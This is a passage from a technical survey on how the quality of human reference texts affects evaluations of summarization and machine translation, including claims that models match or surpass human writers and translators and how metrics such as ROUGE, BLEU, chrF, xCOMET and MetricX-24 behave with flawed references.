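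They then compared ROUGE-L with the ratings across all the systems. On XSum, its Kendall correlation with faithfulness was −0.27, so systems that resembled the references more tended to be less faithful. But its correlation with coherence was 0.71, and the XSum references were coherent, with an average rating of 4.13. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references were reasonably relevant, ROUGE-L's correlation with relevance was 0.72. Evidently, a reference-based metric can track the aspects of quality that the references get right and still mislead on others.

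For 100 of the articles, Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers to write new summaries of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. The BBC articles they received had the opening sentence put back. The table shows ratings for a sample of their summaries, the original references and the model's summaries, averaged over both collections.

| Summaries | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
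|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSum went from negative to positive when the freelancers' summaries replaced the original references. The formula and the systems stayed the same, so the original references had caused the negative correlation.

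The new summaries also allowed a fairer comparison between people and the model. Annotators looked at 100 pairs of about equal length and preferred the freelancers' summaries and Instruct Davinci's equally often. The model copied much longer passages from the article, averaging 12 words compared with about two for the freelancers. Zhang and colleagues had expected the freelancers' tighter style to fit in more facts, but annotators found their summaries more informative only 51% of the time.

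Some researchers have since used models to write the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) does this because the original references are poor, and cites ratings of 4.5 out of 5 for language models' summaries and 3.6 for the original references. This may be a sensible way to rank small models, but it would not help in comparing models with people, because a person's summary would lose points for differing from a model's.

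### The claim that models had surpassed people

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, argued that most conventional research on summarization had become unnecessary. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks: summarizing single news articles, groups of articles, dialogues and computer code, and summarizing English news in Chinese. Each task had 50 items chosen to be too recent for the models to have seen, and two graduate students compared the summaries in pairs. The students preferred the models' summaries to the human ones on every task.

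Pu and colleagues used new items, but their human texts were of the same kind as in older datasets. For single news articles, they followed the CNN/DailyMail method and took the reference from the same sort of website. For the Chinese task, they ran these references through Google Translate and had a student correct the result. Beating such texts is weak evidence of how a model compares with someone who sets out to write a good summary.

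Pu and colleagues also counted hallucinated sentences, and found 151 in the human summaries and 43 in GPT-4's. Based on the shares they reported as extrinsic, about 107 of the human hallucinations and 17 of GPT-4's added information that was not in the source, while about 44 and 26 misrepresented it. For code, the totals were 46 and 9, but only about five human sentences and six of GPT-4's contradicted the source. For groups of news articles, people still contradicted the source more often, in about 17 sentences to GPT-4's 3. Most of the overall difference came from added information, and Pu and colleagues did not report whether it was true.

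*Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024) reported a similar result. Evaluators read one human and two model summaries of a scientific paper and chose the best. The model summaries got 83% of the votes, but random choice would have given them about 67% because they were two of the three options. The test covered only 30 papers.

Liu and colleagues set out to test the claim on a larger scale. They compared human summaries with those of five models that were among the strongest in spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The material came from five collections:

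- CNNSum, Chinese web novels with synopses by human editors
- SciNews, research papers with news articles about them for general readers
- DiverseSumm, groups of news articles about the same event
- VISTA, recorded conference talks with the abstracts of the papers presented
- EurLexSum, European Union laws with official summaries in 24 languages

For each of 1,820 items, three annotators saw the source and six summaries in random order. They were not told that a person had written one of the summaries. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked all six by overall quality.

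In these rankings, the human summary beat the model's in 66% to 90% of pairings, depending on the model and the collection. Human summaries scored higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on average. On coherence, they scored 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the five models judged summaries other than their own, they also chose the human one in 70% to 95% of pairings.

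The human summaries were shorter than the models', so length does not explain this result, although it partly explained the result for copied sentences in the OpenAI study. The wording of the instructions does not explain it either. On a subset of 120 items, the human summaries won on informativeness 71% of the time with the standard prompt, 75% with a single-sentence prompt, 66% when the models were asked to list the main claims before writing, and 69% when they were asked to check and revise a draft.

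### What could explain the conflict

The choice of human texts probably accounts for much of the disagreement with Pu and colleagues. An editor's synopsis or the official summary of a law is meant for someone who has not read the original, while a news site's bullet points appear alongside the article and its headline. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models might have seen the references in training. They had 81 screened crowd workers write 120 new summaries without AI tools, from the same instructions the models received, and the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every collection. The increases were only 0.03 to 0.09 points, with 24 summaries per collection, so they may be noise. The more important finding is that the new summaries kept the lead.

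Better references cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Zhang and colleagues' freelancers also wrote new summaries and only matched a much weaker model. The tasks also differed. The freelancers condensed one short news article in 12 to 15 minutes, while Liu and colleagues' writers had up to two hours for each item, and their sources included whole novels and long research papers. When models judged the summaries, the human lead on informativeness was 0.18 for the shortest third of the SciNews papers and 0.54 for the longest third. People may have more room to do better when there is more to select from. DiverseSumm is the only one of the five collections that uses news articles, and its writers had to reconcile several reports. None of these studies compares 2026 models with newly written summaries of single news articles, the task the original claim was mostly about.

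Liu and colleagues put more weight on how earlier studies asked the question. They argue that someone who picks a favourite may be swayed by smooth prose and overlook missing content, which separate scores for each dimension reveal. The gap between the models' coherence and informativeness fits this account. But their own annotators also ranked the human summaries higher overall, so asking for an overall preference does not in itself put models ahead. Scoring the same summaries for informativeness and faithfulness may have made the annotators give content more weight when they ranked them. Separate scores do not guarantee a human lead either. Zhang and colleagues also used them, and their freelancers were slightly ahead of the models on coherence and slightly behind on faithfulness and relevance, the reverse of the pattern in 2026.

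The annotators may matter more than the form of the question. When Zhang and colleagues asked for an overall preference between freelancers and the model, agreement among annotators was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One annotator had also been a writer on the project and wrote in their own words, yet preferred the model's copied phrasing 57% of the time. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), agreement among experts comparing summaries by different models was only 0.044. An even split between people and a model can therefore be the average of individual preferences that are largely unrelated.

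Liu and colleagues achieved agreement of 0.70 or higher on every dimension in the 2026 study by selecting raters strictly. Five experts with doctorates scored 20 items in their own field, and candidates had to match their scores closely on all four dimensions. Of 787 people who tried, 167 passed, and the researchers later excluded anyone whose scores drifted too far from the others'. This makes the ratings more reliable and probably removed people who skimmed the source or judged by style, but it also means the results reflect the five experts' standards. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* warns that agreement obtained through a tighter protocol can be artificial and conceal real differences in what readers like.

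The studies may thus have measured different things. Goyal and colleagues asked what ordinary readers would like to see on a website, while Liu and colleagues had trained people check summaries against their sources. A model could do well on the first test and poorly on the second. The second matters more to a lawyer relying on a summary of a regulation.

### When background knowledge counts as an error

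Many checks for factual errors are reference-free. They compare each statement in the summary with the source and count anything the source does not support as a hallucination. These checks don't require human writers to match anyone's wording, but they penalize writers who add correct background that the source doesn't mention.

Suppose a summary makes n claims, of which s have support in the source, b are true but come from elsewhere, and the rest are false. A source-only check and one that also consults outside evidence give

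source-only score = s/n

score with outside evidence = (s + b)/n

In the following invented case, each summary makes ten claims.

| | Person's summary | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by the source | 7 | 8 |
| True claims from elsewhere | 3 | 0 |
| False claims | 0 | 2 |
| Source-only score | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Score with outside evidence | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The source-only check puts the model first even though it is the only one that made mistakes.

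Liu and colleagues saw something similar with SciNews. They used four automatic tools that split a summary into claims and check each against the source and web search results. Across the five collections, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on average. When the researchers turned off the web search, the human summaries in SciNews scored 0.689, lower than all five models, which averaged 0.741. Science journalists explain terms and supply context that a research paper leaves out, and without the search, the tools counted these additions as unsupported. With the search on, the human summaries scored highest.

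On the other four collections, people stayed ahead by about 0.06 even when the tools used only the source. The bias therefore depends on how much background the writers add, and it cannot by itself explain why earlier studies found people less accurate. It does cast doubt on some of the evidence against the old references, because the OpenAI labelers marked down any addition and Pu and colleagues counted additions as hallucinations. XSum is an especially odd case, because its references are the journalists' opening sentences, which were part of the articles until the makers of the collection removed them.

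Treating every addition as an error was a reasonable shortcut for the models of 2020, because Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were false. They still argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge if doing so improves the summary and the result is accurate, but noted that researchers disagreed about this.

Checking against the web also has weaknesses. The SciNews references are published news articles, so a search may return the reference itself as evidence that it is correct. All four tools also used GPT-5.4, one of the models being compared, to judge the evidence. Whether a summary should add background depends on the instructions. The SciNews prompt invited the models to explain technical terms, while the prompts for the other collections told them to add nothing that was not in the source. The people who wrote the references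 never saw those instructions.

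## Translation: from claims of human parity to references that rank below models

A translator has less freedom than a summarizer, because the source determines nearly everything the translation should contain. Even so, the choice of reference can decide whether a model appears to match people. It probably did so in 2019, when WMT reported that several systems translated news from German into English as well as a person. More recently, WMT's annotators have often ranked the professional reference translations below the best models' output.

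### The parity claim of 2019

Toral (2020) re-examined three results from WMT 2019 in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*. He defines human parity as no significant difference between the ratings of a model and a human translator, and superhuman performance as significantly higher ratings for the model. WMT had reported parity for German-to-English and English-to-Russian, and superhuman performance for English-to-German.

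For the two directions out of English, evaluators judged every translation, including the human one, against the English source. For German–English, they judged translations against a human reference, so they did not need to know German. WMT therefore needed two human translations, one to serve as the reference and one to be rated against it along with the models' translations. The second human translation's ratings did not differ significantly from the best model's, and this was the claim of parity.

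The gold text could not itself be scored. This resembles held-out scoring, except that people gave the scores, and it has the same weakness in that the second translator may have lost points for differing from the first. Toral used BLEU to see how similar the three texts were. The model's translation scored 35.9 against the gold text and 26.5 against the second human translation, while the two human translations scored 21.9 against each other. As in the variance illustration, the model's translation was closer to each human translation than they were to each other.

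Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether evaluators favour translations that resemble the reference, so Toral repeated the comparison without a reference. Two translators and one non-translator, a native English speaker with advanced German, saw the source and ranked all three translations of 317 sentences side by side. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred one translation to another. The remaining cases were ties.

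| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold text vs model | 39% vs 40% | 42% vs 46% | 22% vs 59% |
| Second human translation vs model | 46% vs 34% | 57% vs 35% | 19% vs 66% |
| Second human translation vs gold text | 49% vs 35% | 56% vs 37% | 30% vs 40% |

The translators rated the gold text about as good as the model's output, and the second human translation clearly better than both. WMT had therefore scored the better human translation against a weaker one, and had found it no better than the model's output. Toral concluded that reference bias seemed to have contributed to the parity claim.

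It was probably not the only cause. Toral also changed who judged and how much of the surrounding text they could see. WMT's evaluators had been crowd workers and translation researchers, and crowd workers tend to overlook subtle errors. The English–Russian claim did not hold up either, although it had never depended on a reference. Translators preferred the human text by 42% to 34%, and non-translators by 46% to 36%. For English–German, neither group had a significant preference, which reduced the claim from superhuman performance to parity.

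The German–English result also rests on only three people, one of whom preferred the model to both human texts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two translators scored 0.32 with each other, and 0.11 and 0.13 with the non-translator. Toral's conclusion depends on the assumption that translators are the better judges.

### Translationese and paraphrased references

Even good translators tend to keep the source's word order and choose the nearest equivalent of each word, and they sometimes simplify. Researchers call the resulting style *translationese*. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, argued that it distorts automatic scores. If the reference follows the source closely, a metric that counts shared phrases will give higher scores to translations that do the same than to ones that read as if they were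 originally written in the target language.

They tested this on English–German translations by the 22 systems that entered WMT 2019. A professional translation service wrote a second reference for every sentence, using software that blocked copying and pasting. Other linguists then paraphrased both the original and the new reference. In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists changed so little that the scores hardly moved. Freitag and colleagues therefore told them to change as much as they could without altering the meaning. They were to read each sentence several times, note its key concepts, write their own version without looking at the original, and then rework any phrases that were still too similar.

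One of the sentences was the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The ordinary German translation keeps the English order, with the bells first and the churches' problems last. One paraphrase starts with the problems and makes them the subject. In English it would read roughly "The problems in Harlem's churches make St. Martin's bells go quiet".

The researchers computed BLEU with each set of references and compared the resulting ranking of the 22 systems with WMT's human ratings. They also had people rate, from 0 to 100, how well each reference expressed the meaning of the source.

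| References used | Rating of the references | Agreement of BLEU with people (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second ordinary translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Both ordinary translations together | – | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases together | – | 0.79 |
| All four together | – | 0.75 |

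The 22 systems form 231 pairs, so a rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means, ignoring ties, that BLEU ordered about eight more pairs correctly. The gain is modest, but most pairs were easy to order because the systems ranged from weak to very good. Paraphrased references also improved agreement for the other metrics tested, including those based on embeddings. They helped with systems trained by back-translation, which makes output more fluent by using text originally written in the target language. Ordinary references gave these systems little advantage in BLEU scores, but with paraphrased references BLEU ranked them as people did.

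Adding a second ordinary translation did little to improve agreement, which was 0.75 with both references and 0.72 and 0.76 with each alone. BLEU gives credit for a phrase that occurs in any of the references, so a second one should help when translators choose different wordings. But if both translators follow the source, BLEU still rewards much the same style. In the variance illustration, translationese shifts the mean towards the source, and averaging over more translators who share that tendency does not remove it.

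Adding the paraphrases to the ordinary references did not help either. The paraphrases share fewer phrases with the systems' output, and the ordinary references usually contain those already, so the total number of matches barely changes.

People rated both paraphrases lower as translations than the texts they came from, yet BLEU agreed better with human judgment when it used either paraphrase as the reference. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the lower ratings are partly an artefact, because a translation in the same order as the source is easier to check. If so, judging from the source does not fully remove the bias, and human judges too may mark down a translator who rewrites a sentence boldly.

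Paraphrasing the references makes BLEU better at ranking models, but a model still can't score higher than the reference it is compared with. To compare people with models, WMT has to evaluate the human translation alongside the models' translations in every language pair.

### Human references as contestants, 2022 to 2024

In WMT's MQM campaigns, annotators also score the human reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a study of how metrics react to faulty references, tallied the results for three years. The table shows the average error score per segment, where lower is better. English–German had two human translations in 2022 and 2024.

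| Year and direction | Rank of the human reference | Its segments with a marked error | Its error score | Best model's error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30% and 36% | 0.64 and 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 2022 English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 41% | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86% | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| 2023 English–German | 1 of 13 | 59% | 3.09 | 3.81 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 30% | 1.18 | 1.33 |
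| 2023 Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 87% | 4.86 | 2.10 |
| 2024 English–German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 42% and 48% | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 19% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 32% | 1.38 | 1.25 |

The human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Annotators marked errors in at least 19% of the reference's segments in every pair, and in over 85% in two pairs. Few references therefore deserved to be called a gold standard, even when they ranked first.

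The share of reference segments with errors is weak evidence of whether people translate worse than models. In 2022, the English–Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and still beat every model, while in 2024 the English–Spanish reference had errors in only 19% and came eighth. Kim and colleagues point out that the two language pairs with the highest shares were also those in which annotators marked the most errors in the models' output. For English–Chinese, three people annotated each segment instead of one, so a segment probably counts as faulty if any of them marked an error. English–Chinese averaged only 0.90 errors per segment, compared with 2.77 for Chinese–English.

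Many of the errors were also trivial. Slips such as typos and faulty punctuation were the most common type that Kim and colleagues classified, at about 143 per thousand segments in the median language pair, and only 1% were major. Additions unsupported by the source were rarer, at about 22 per thousand, but half were major.

The human references' ranks depend on which translator WMT hired. In 2022, one of the two English–German references ranked above every model, and the other ranked below the best model. If WMT had commissioned only the second, the human reference would have come first in four of the six language pairs instead of five. The 2023 Chinese–English reference was poor, with an error score more than twice the best model's. The Hebrew–English reference came first, but it was probably machine output that someone had corrected.

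Three language pairs are also too few to show that models had overtaken people by 2024, and in one of them, Japanese–Chinese, the reference lost by 0.13 points, or one minor error in about eight segments. *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024) covers more languages and reports that human references were in the winning cluster in 7 of 11 pairs. A winning cluster is the group of top entries that statistical tests cannot cleanly separate, so a reference can be in it without ranking first.

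### Harder texts in 2025

By 2025 the WMT organizers thought their test sets had become too easy, so they chose harder ones (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). They used a model that predicts translation quality from the source alone to score candidate documents for difficulty, and kept the hardest in news, social media and speech. For the human evaluation, they selected the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

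In most language pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation, in which they mark minor and major errors and score the passage from 0 to 100. For the two pairs with negative scores in the table, they used MQM, in which a score closer to zero is better. A rank such as 11–13 means that the tests could not place the human translation more precisely.

| Direction | Rank of the human translation | Its score | Best model | Best model's score |
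|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 87.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | 1 | 83.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 89.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 78.5 | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1 | −3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −4.4 |
| English–Korean | 1–3 | −1.9 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | −2.5 |
| English–Maasai | 2 | 9.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 |
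| English–Bhojpuri | 2–3 | 92.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 |
| English–Czech | 3–4 | 84.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4–6 | 90.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 |
| English–Ukrainian | 5–8 | 87.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 |
| English–Serbian | 6 | 88.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 |
| Czech–German | 9–12 | 82.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 |
| English–Russian | 9–11 | 70.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 |
| English–Chinese | 11–13 | 82.1 | Algharb | 88.4 |

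Human translations were in the winning cluster for 6 of the 15 language pairs and alone at the top for five of those. For English–Chinese, ten models scored higher than the human translation. Human translations did well in Icelandic and Estonian, for which models have relatively little text to learn from, but also in Japanese and Korean, so the amount of training text cannot explain the whole pattern.

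The results also do not form a simple trend. The Japanese–Chinese reference ranked second in 2024 and first in 2025. Both the texts and the set of languages had changed, so the fall from 7 of 11 language pairs to 6 of 15 does not show that human translators had become weaker relative to the models. The harder texts did not restore a general human lead, but they may have been harder for the translators too. Kocmi and colleagues note that good references are hard to get even from professionals, especially for texts selected this way.

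Each language pair had its own sponsor, so different agencies translated into different languages. Their work does not necessarily get as much revision as a sworn translation or a published book. The ranks therefore compare models with what a professional agency delivers for such a job, not with the best a person could do. For Czech speech, the translators had the advantage of working from transcripts that someone had corrected against the video, while the models received uncorrected automatic transcripts and the original recordings. The human translation from Czech into German still ranked no higher than ninth.

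Some of the scores are hard to interpret. The human translation into Maasai scored 9.6 out of 100, so either the translation or the annotation went badly wrong. Agreement among the four annotators was only 0.17. Many systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, which may have helped the human translator rank first. Kocmi and colleagues list only one annotator for Czech–German and one for English–Czech, so a single person's taste could have affected those ranks.

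The Russian translation may really have been weak. Two language models that judged 13 of the human translations without a reference gave it the lowest average score, in line with the annotators. But they gave the second-lowest average to the Icelandic translation, which the annotators scored almost ten points above the best model's. The disagreement over Icelandic came mainly from one of the two judges, which its developers had not optimized for that language.

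### What error counts miss

The organizers looked more closely at Serbian. A translation researcher with experience as a translator reviewed the official annotations and found nonexistent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. Some annotators had marked every word in a passage because the output used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic.

The researcher then annotated 40 documents again for nine of the translations, including the human one, marking "rewards" as well as errors. Rewards are passages that depart from the source but keep its full meaning and sound completely natural. About 4% of the words in the human translation were in such passages, compared with around 3.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Shy-hunyuan-MT, and about 1% or less for most of the others. GemTrans, a model from the middle of the ranking, had the highest share, 5.7%, but also made many grammatical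 errors.

When the researcher subtracted the words in error passages and added those in rewarded ones, the human translation moved up to third, behind Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT. The official evaluation may have underrated it, but it was still clearly worse than Gemini's. This was one person's reading of a small sample, but it shows a limit of protocols based on marking errors, which deduct points for clumsy translation but cannot add any for inspired translation. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this is one reason why literary texts, surprisingly, received the highest scores.

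### Post-edited references in 2026

For 2026, WMT changed both the evaluation and the references. Annotators now see three translations of the same text at once, much as Toral's did, and score each after marking its errors. WMT (2026) told participants in its evaluation task that only some language pairs would have references, and that these would be either *post-edited* machine translations, which a person has corrected, or pseudo-references, which come from automatic selection and review.

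This may produce cleaner references at lower cost, but, like the model-written references for news summaries, they are unsuitable for comparing models with people.

The 2026 entries included two kinds of human work, post-edited translations and translations written from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), by the same three authors as *REBEAL*, describes how their automatic judge, FACET, ranked the entries using a language model and no reference. FACET ranked the post-edited translations first or second in every language pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3. The translations written from scratch ranked between 8th and 20th, with an average of 13.3.

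A program, not WMT's annotators, produced these ranks, and Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for them. Post-edited translations may be more polished than a translator's first draft. Or the program may penalize the freer choices of someone translating from scratch, but not the closeness to the source that is typical of post-edited machine output. That would be the bias Freitag and colleagues found in BLEU, but in a metric that doesn't use references. Kim and colleagues say that only human judgments can decide between the two explanations. Even if the post-edited translations deserve first place, they began as a model's output, so their success would not show that people translate better than models.

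## What translation metrics do when the reference is wrong

Errors like those WMT's annotators marked in human references can lower a correct translation's score, because a difference between two texts does not show which one is wrong. Two 2026 experiments measured this effect by changing the reference while keeping the translation fixed.

### Seven kinds of planted error

Kim and colleagues damaged the German, Chinese and Korean references for 705 English segments, each a sentence or short passage. Human translators had written the references, and an editor had revised them. To check the damage, two native speakers of each language compared 300 clean references with their damaged versions. They preferred the clean one in 99.8% of cases and called the rest ties.

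The researchers then scored the same translation twice, once against the clean reference r and once against the damaged reference r̃. Their main measure is the violation rate, the share of segments in which the damaged reference yields the higher score:

violation rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[M(xᵢ, yᵢ, r̃ᵢ) > M(xᵢ, yᵢ, rᵢ)]

N is the number of segments, and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not.

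The table gives the rates for three of the five reference-based metrics tested, averaged over the languages. chrF measures the overlap of short runs of characters. xCOMET is a successor to COMET that also marks errors in the output. MetricX-24 is a Google metric trained to predict MQM penalties from 0 to 25.

| Change to the reference | chrF | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters reversed or deleted | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
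| Fragments left in English | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Translation into a third language instead | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Neighbouring segment instead | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Neighbouring segment added at the end | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Names replaced with other names | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Most of the damage lowered the scores, which Kim and colleagues count as correct behaviour. That standard is debatable, because the translation is as good as it was before and an ideal metric would give it the same score. Kim and colleagues also say that a metric should ignore typos and text in the wrong language. But a metric that ignored these errors almost perfectly could have a violation rate near 0.5, because tiny fluctuations would decide which score was higher.

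The third-language references raised MetricX-24's penalty by only 0.78 points, compared with 7.11 for a neighbouring segment in the right language. A Chinese translation of the source still has the right meaning, so a multilingual metric may reasonably compare it with a German output. The same tolerance is a fault when the output is in the wrong language. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that MetricX-24 did not penalize translations into modern Chinese instead of English, although the other reference-based metrics did.

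A change in the ranking of systems matters more than a change in their scores. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems (36 pairs) with clean references and again with damaged ones. Replacing names in the references reversed the order of 6 to 8 pairs under chrF, depending on the language, and 1 to 3 under xCOMET and MetricX-24. References in a third language reversed 3 or 4 pairs under xCOMET and MetricX-24 but at most one under chrF. The chrF result is odd because a German translation and a Chinese reference can share little except numbers, punctuation and the occasional name. The other five kinds of damage reversed no more than two pairs.

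### Why did swapped names raise the scores?

Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects a swapped name in the reference. The swap raised chrF scores by an average of 43 points out of 100, which replacing a name should not do. In one of their examples, "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" becomes "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited", so a translation with the right name shares fewer characters with the reference. Even if the new name happened to match the translation better, only the character matches in and around the name would change.

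In the published procedure, a program called spaCy found the names in each text, and GPT-5.5 received only a list of them and returned a replacement for each. GPT-5.5 never saw the sentences, so it could not have caused the rise by rewriting them.

A published example suggests a different explanation. The English source is "On a full charge, it gives me a runtime of about 4 hours." The clean German reference, "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden", contains no person, place or organization to replace. The version with a swapped name is a different translation of the source, "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden" (roughly "Weber charged, it lasts about 4 hours"). "Weber" has probably replaced "Voll" (fully), which spaCy may have mistagged as a surname because it was capitalized at the start of the sentence.

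The averages also suggest that the reference with swapped names was nearly a copy of the translation being scored. In German, third-language references lowered chrF by 52.6 points, so the average with clean references must have been at least 52.6. Swapping names raised the score by 32.8, to at least 85. The same sum gives at least 83 for Korean and 81 for Chinese. These figures are approximate because only about half of the segments contained names to swap. For comparison, two professional German translations of the same texts averaged 52 to 60 against each other in another part of the study.

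The score also rose most, by 49 points, in segments with the fewest names, and least, by 33, in those with the most. If the swaps had raised the score, more swaps should have raised it further. The pattern makes more sense if the researchers swapped names in a text that already resembled the scored translation, so that each swap made the two less alike.

They may therefore have started from the wrong German text, perhaps the scored translation itself. Another candidate is the first human translation of each segment. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) explain in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* that the collection that supplied the references contains both this version and the revised one. Using the first version by mistake would explain the rise only if the scored translation closely resembled it. These explanations are inferred from averages and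 one example, and only the underlying data could confirm them.

One result fits the original account better. Kim and colleagues gave a translation model, Qwen3.5-27B, each English segment with either a clean or a damaged reference, and measured how much further the damage moved the model's output from the clean reference. Swapped names moved it by 1.4 points of edit distance, while the other six kinds of damage moved it by 23 to 25. The small shift for swapped names would be expected if that reference differed from the clean one only in its names.

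They interpret the small change as a sign that the model checked the names against the source, and they recommend training metrics to do the same. But a name is only a word or two, so the edit distance would stay small even if the model had copied the wrong one.

The violation rate of 0.98 for chrF is thus poor evidence about the effect of a wrong name, and the same doubt applies to the 8 reversed pairs. The rates for xCOMET and MetricX-24 may also be too high, since a reference worded like the translation would partly offset the penalty for a wrong name. But both metrics gave lower scores on average when the names were wrong, so saying that no metric detects the change is an overstatement.

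It is still plausible that these metrics often miss a single wrong name. xCOMET's violation rate fell from 0.38 in segments with the fewest names to 0.09 in those with the most, and MetricX-24's fell from 0.30 to 0.12. In the WMT annotations that record name errors separately, 87% of the reference segments with a name error had exactly one.

Averaging the score with a reference-free one cannot reduce the violation rate. The reference-free score Q(x, y) is the same for both references, so (M + Q)/2 is higher for the damaged one exactly when M is. Taking the lower of the two scores reduced xCOMET's rate for swapped names from 0.38 to 0.21, largely because in 55% to 80% of segments the lower score was the reference-free one, which does not depend on the reference.

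### References with real errors

The doubts about the swapped names do not affect a smaller check, which used the translators' own errors. Kim and colleagues treated one of the two English–German human translations from WMT 2024 as the output and the other as the reference. They kept the 288 segments in which annotators had marked no error in the output. Annotators had marked at least one error in the reference for 215 of these segments and none for the other 73.

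| Metric | Correlation with human scores, error-free references | Correlation with human scores, flawed references |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| xCOMET | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CometKiwi (reference-free) | 0.34 | 0.27 |

CometKiwi does not use the reference, yet its correlation fell as much as xCOMET's. The segments with flawed references were probably harder to score for other reasons, and the errors in the references may not have affected xCOMET at all.

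Only chrF changed sign, and the sample is small. With 73 segments, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.36, so chrF may have had no relation to the human scores even with error-free references. It is also unclear which human scores Kim and colleagues used. The output had no marked errors in any of the 288 segments, so its own MQM scores should all be zero, which would make any correlation with them undefined. They present the check only as support for their main experiment.

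### Replacing the source or the reference

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, tested which of its two comparison texts a hybrid metric relies on more. They took 6,902 correct translations from ACES, a collection of test cases for translation metrics, covering 14 directions into or out of English. They scored each translation y with its own source x and reference r. Then they replaced either the source or the reference with one from another example in the same language pair, written here as x′ and r′:

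source effect = M(x, y, r) − M(x′, y, r)

reference effect = M(x, y, r) − M(x, y, r′)

Gain and colleagues reversed the signs for MetricX-24, where a lower score is better. When the source is unrelated, y no longer translates it, so the score should fall sharply. An unrelated reference leaves y a correct translation, so they argue that the reference effect should be much smaller than the source effect. For all three metrics, it was larger on average.

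| | COMET | xCOMET | MetricX-24 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.882 | 0.846 | 3.23 |
| Score with an unrelated source | 0.840 | 0.438 | 12.47 |
| Score with an unrelated reference | 0.446 | 0.236 | 15.59 |
| Reference effect ÷ source effect | 10.43 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Examples in which the reference effect was larger | 99.5% | 96.2% | 74.9% |

COMET's score barely changed when the source was about something unrelated, which its design helps to explain. Rei and colleagues gave its network the embeddings of the output and the reference but left out the source's own embedding, because early tests showed that it added almost nothing. The source affects the score only through the products and differences of its embedding and the output's.

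xCOMET uses the source much more, but its formula still favours the reference. As Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, describe, the program scores a translation three times, using the source alone, the reference alone, and both. It derives a fourth score from the errors it marks, and combines them as

final score = 1/9 × source only + 1/3 × reference only + 1/3 × both + 2/9 × marked errors

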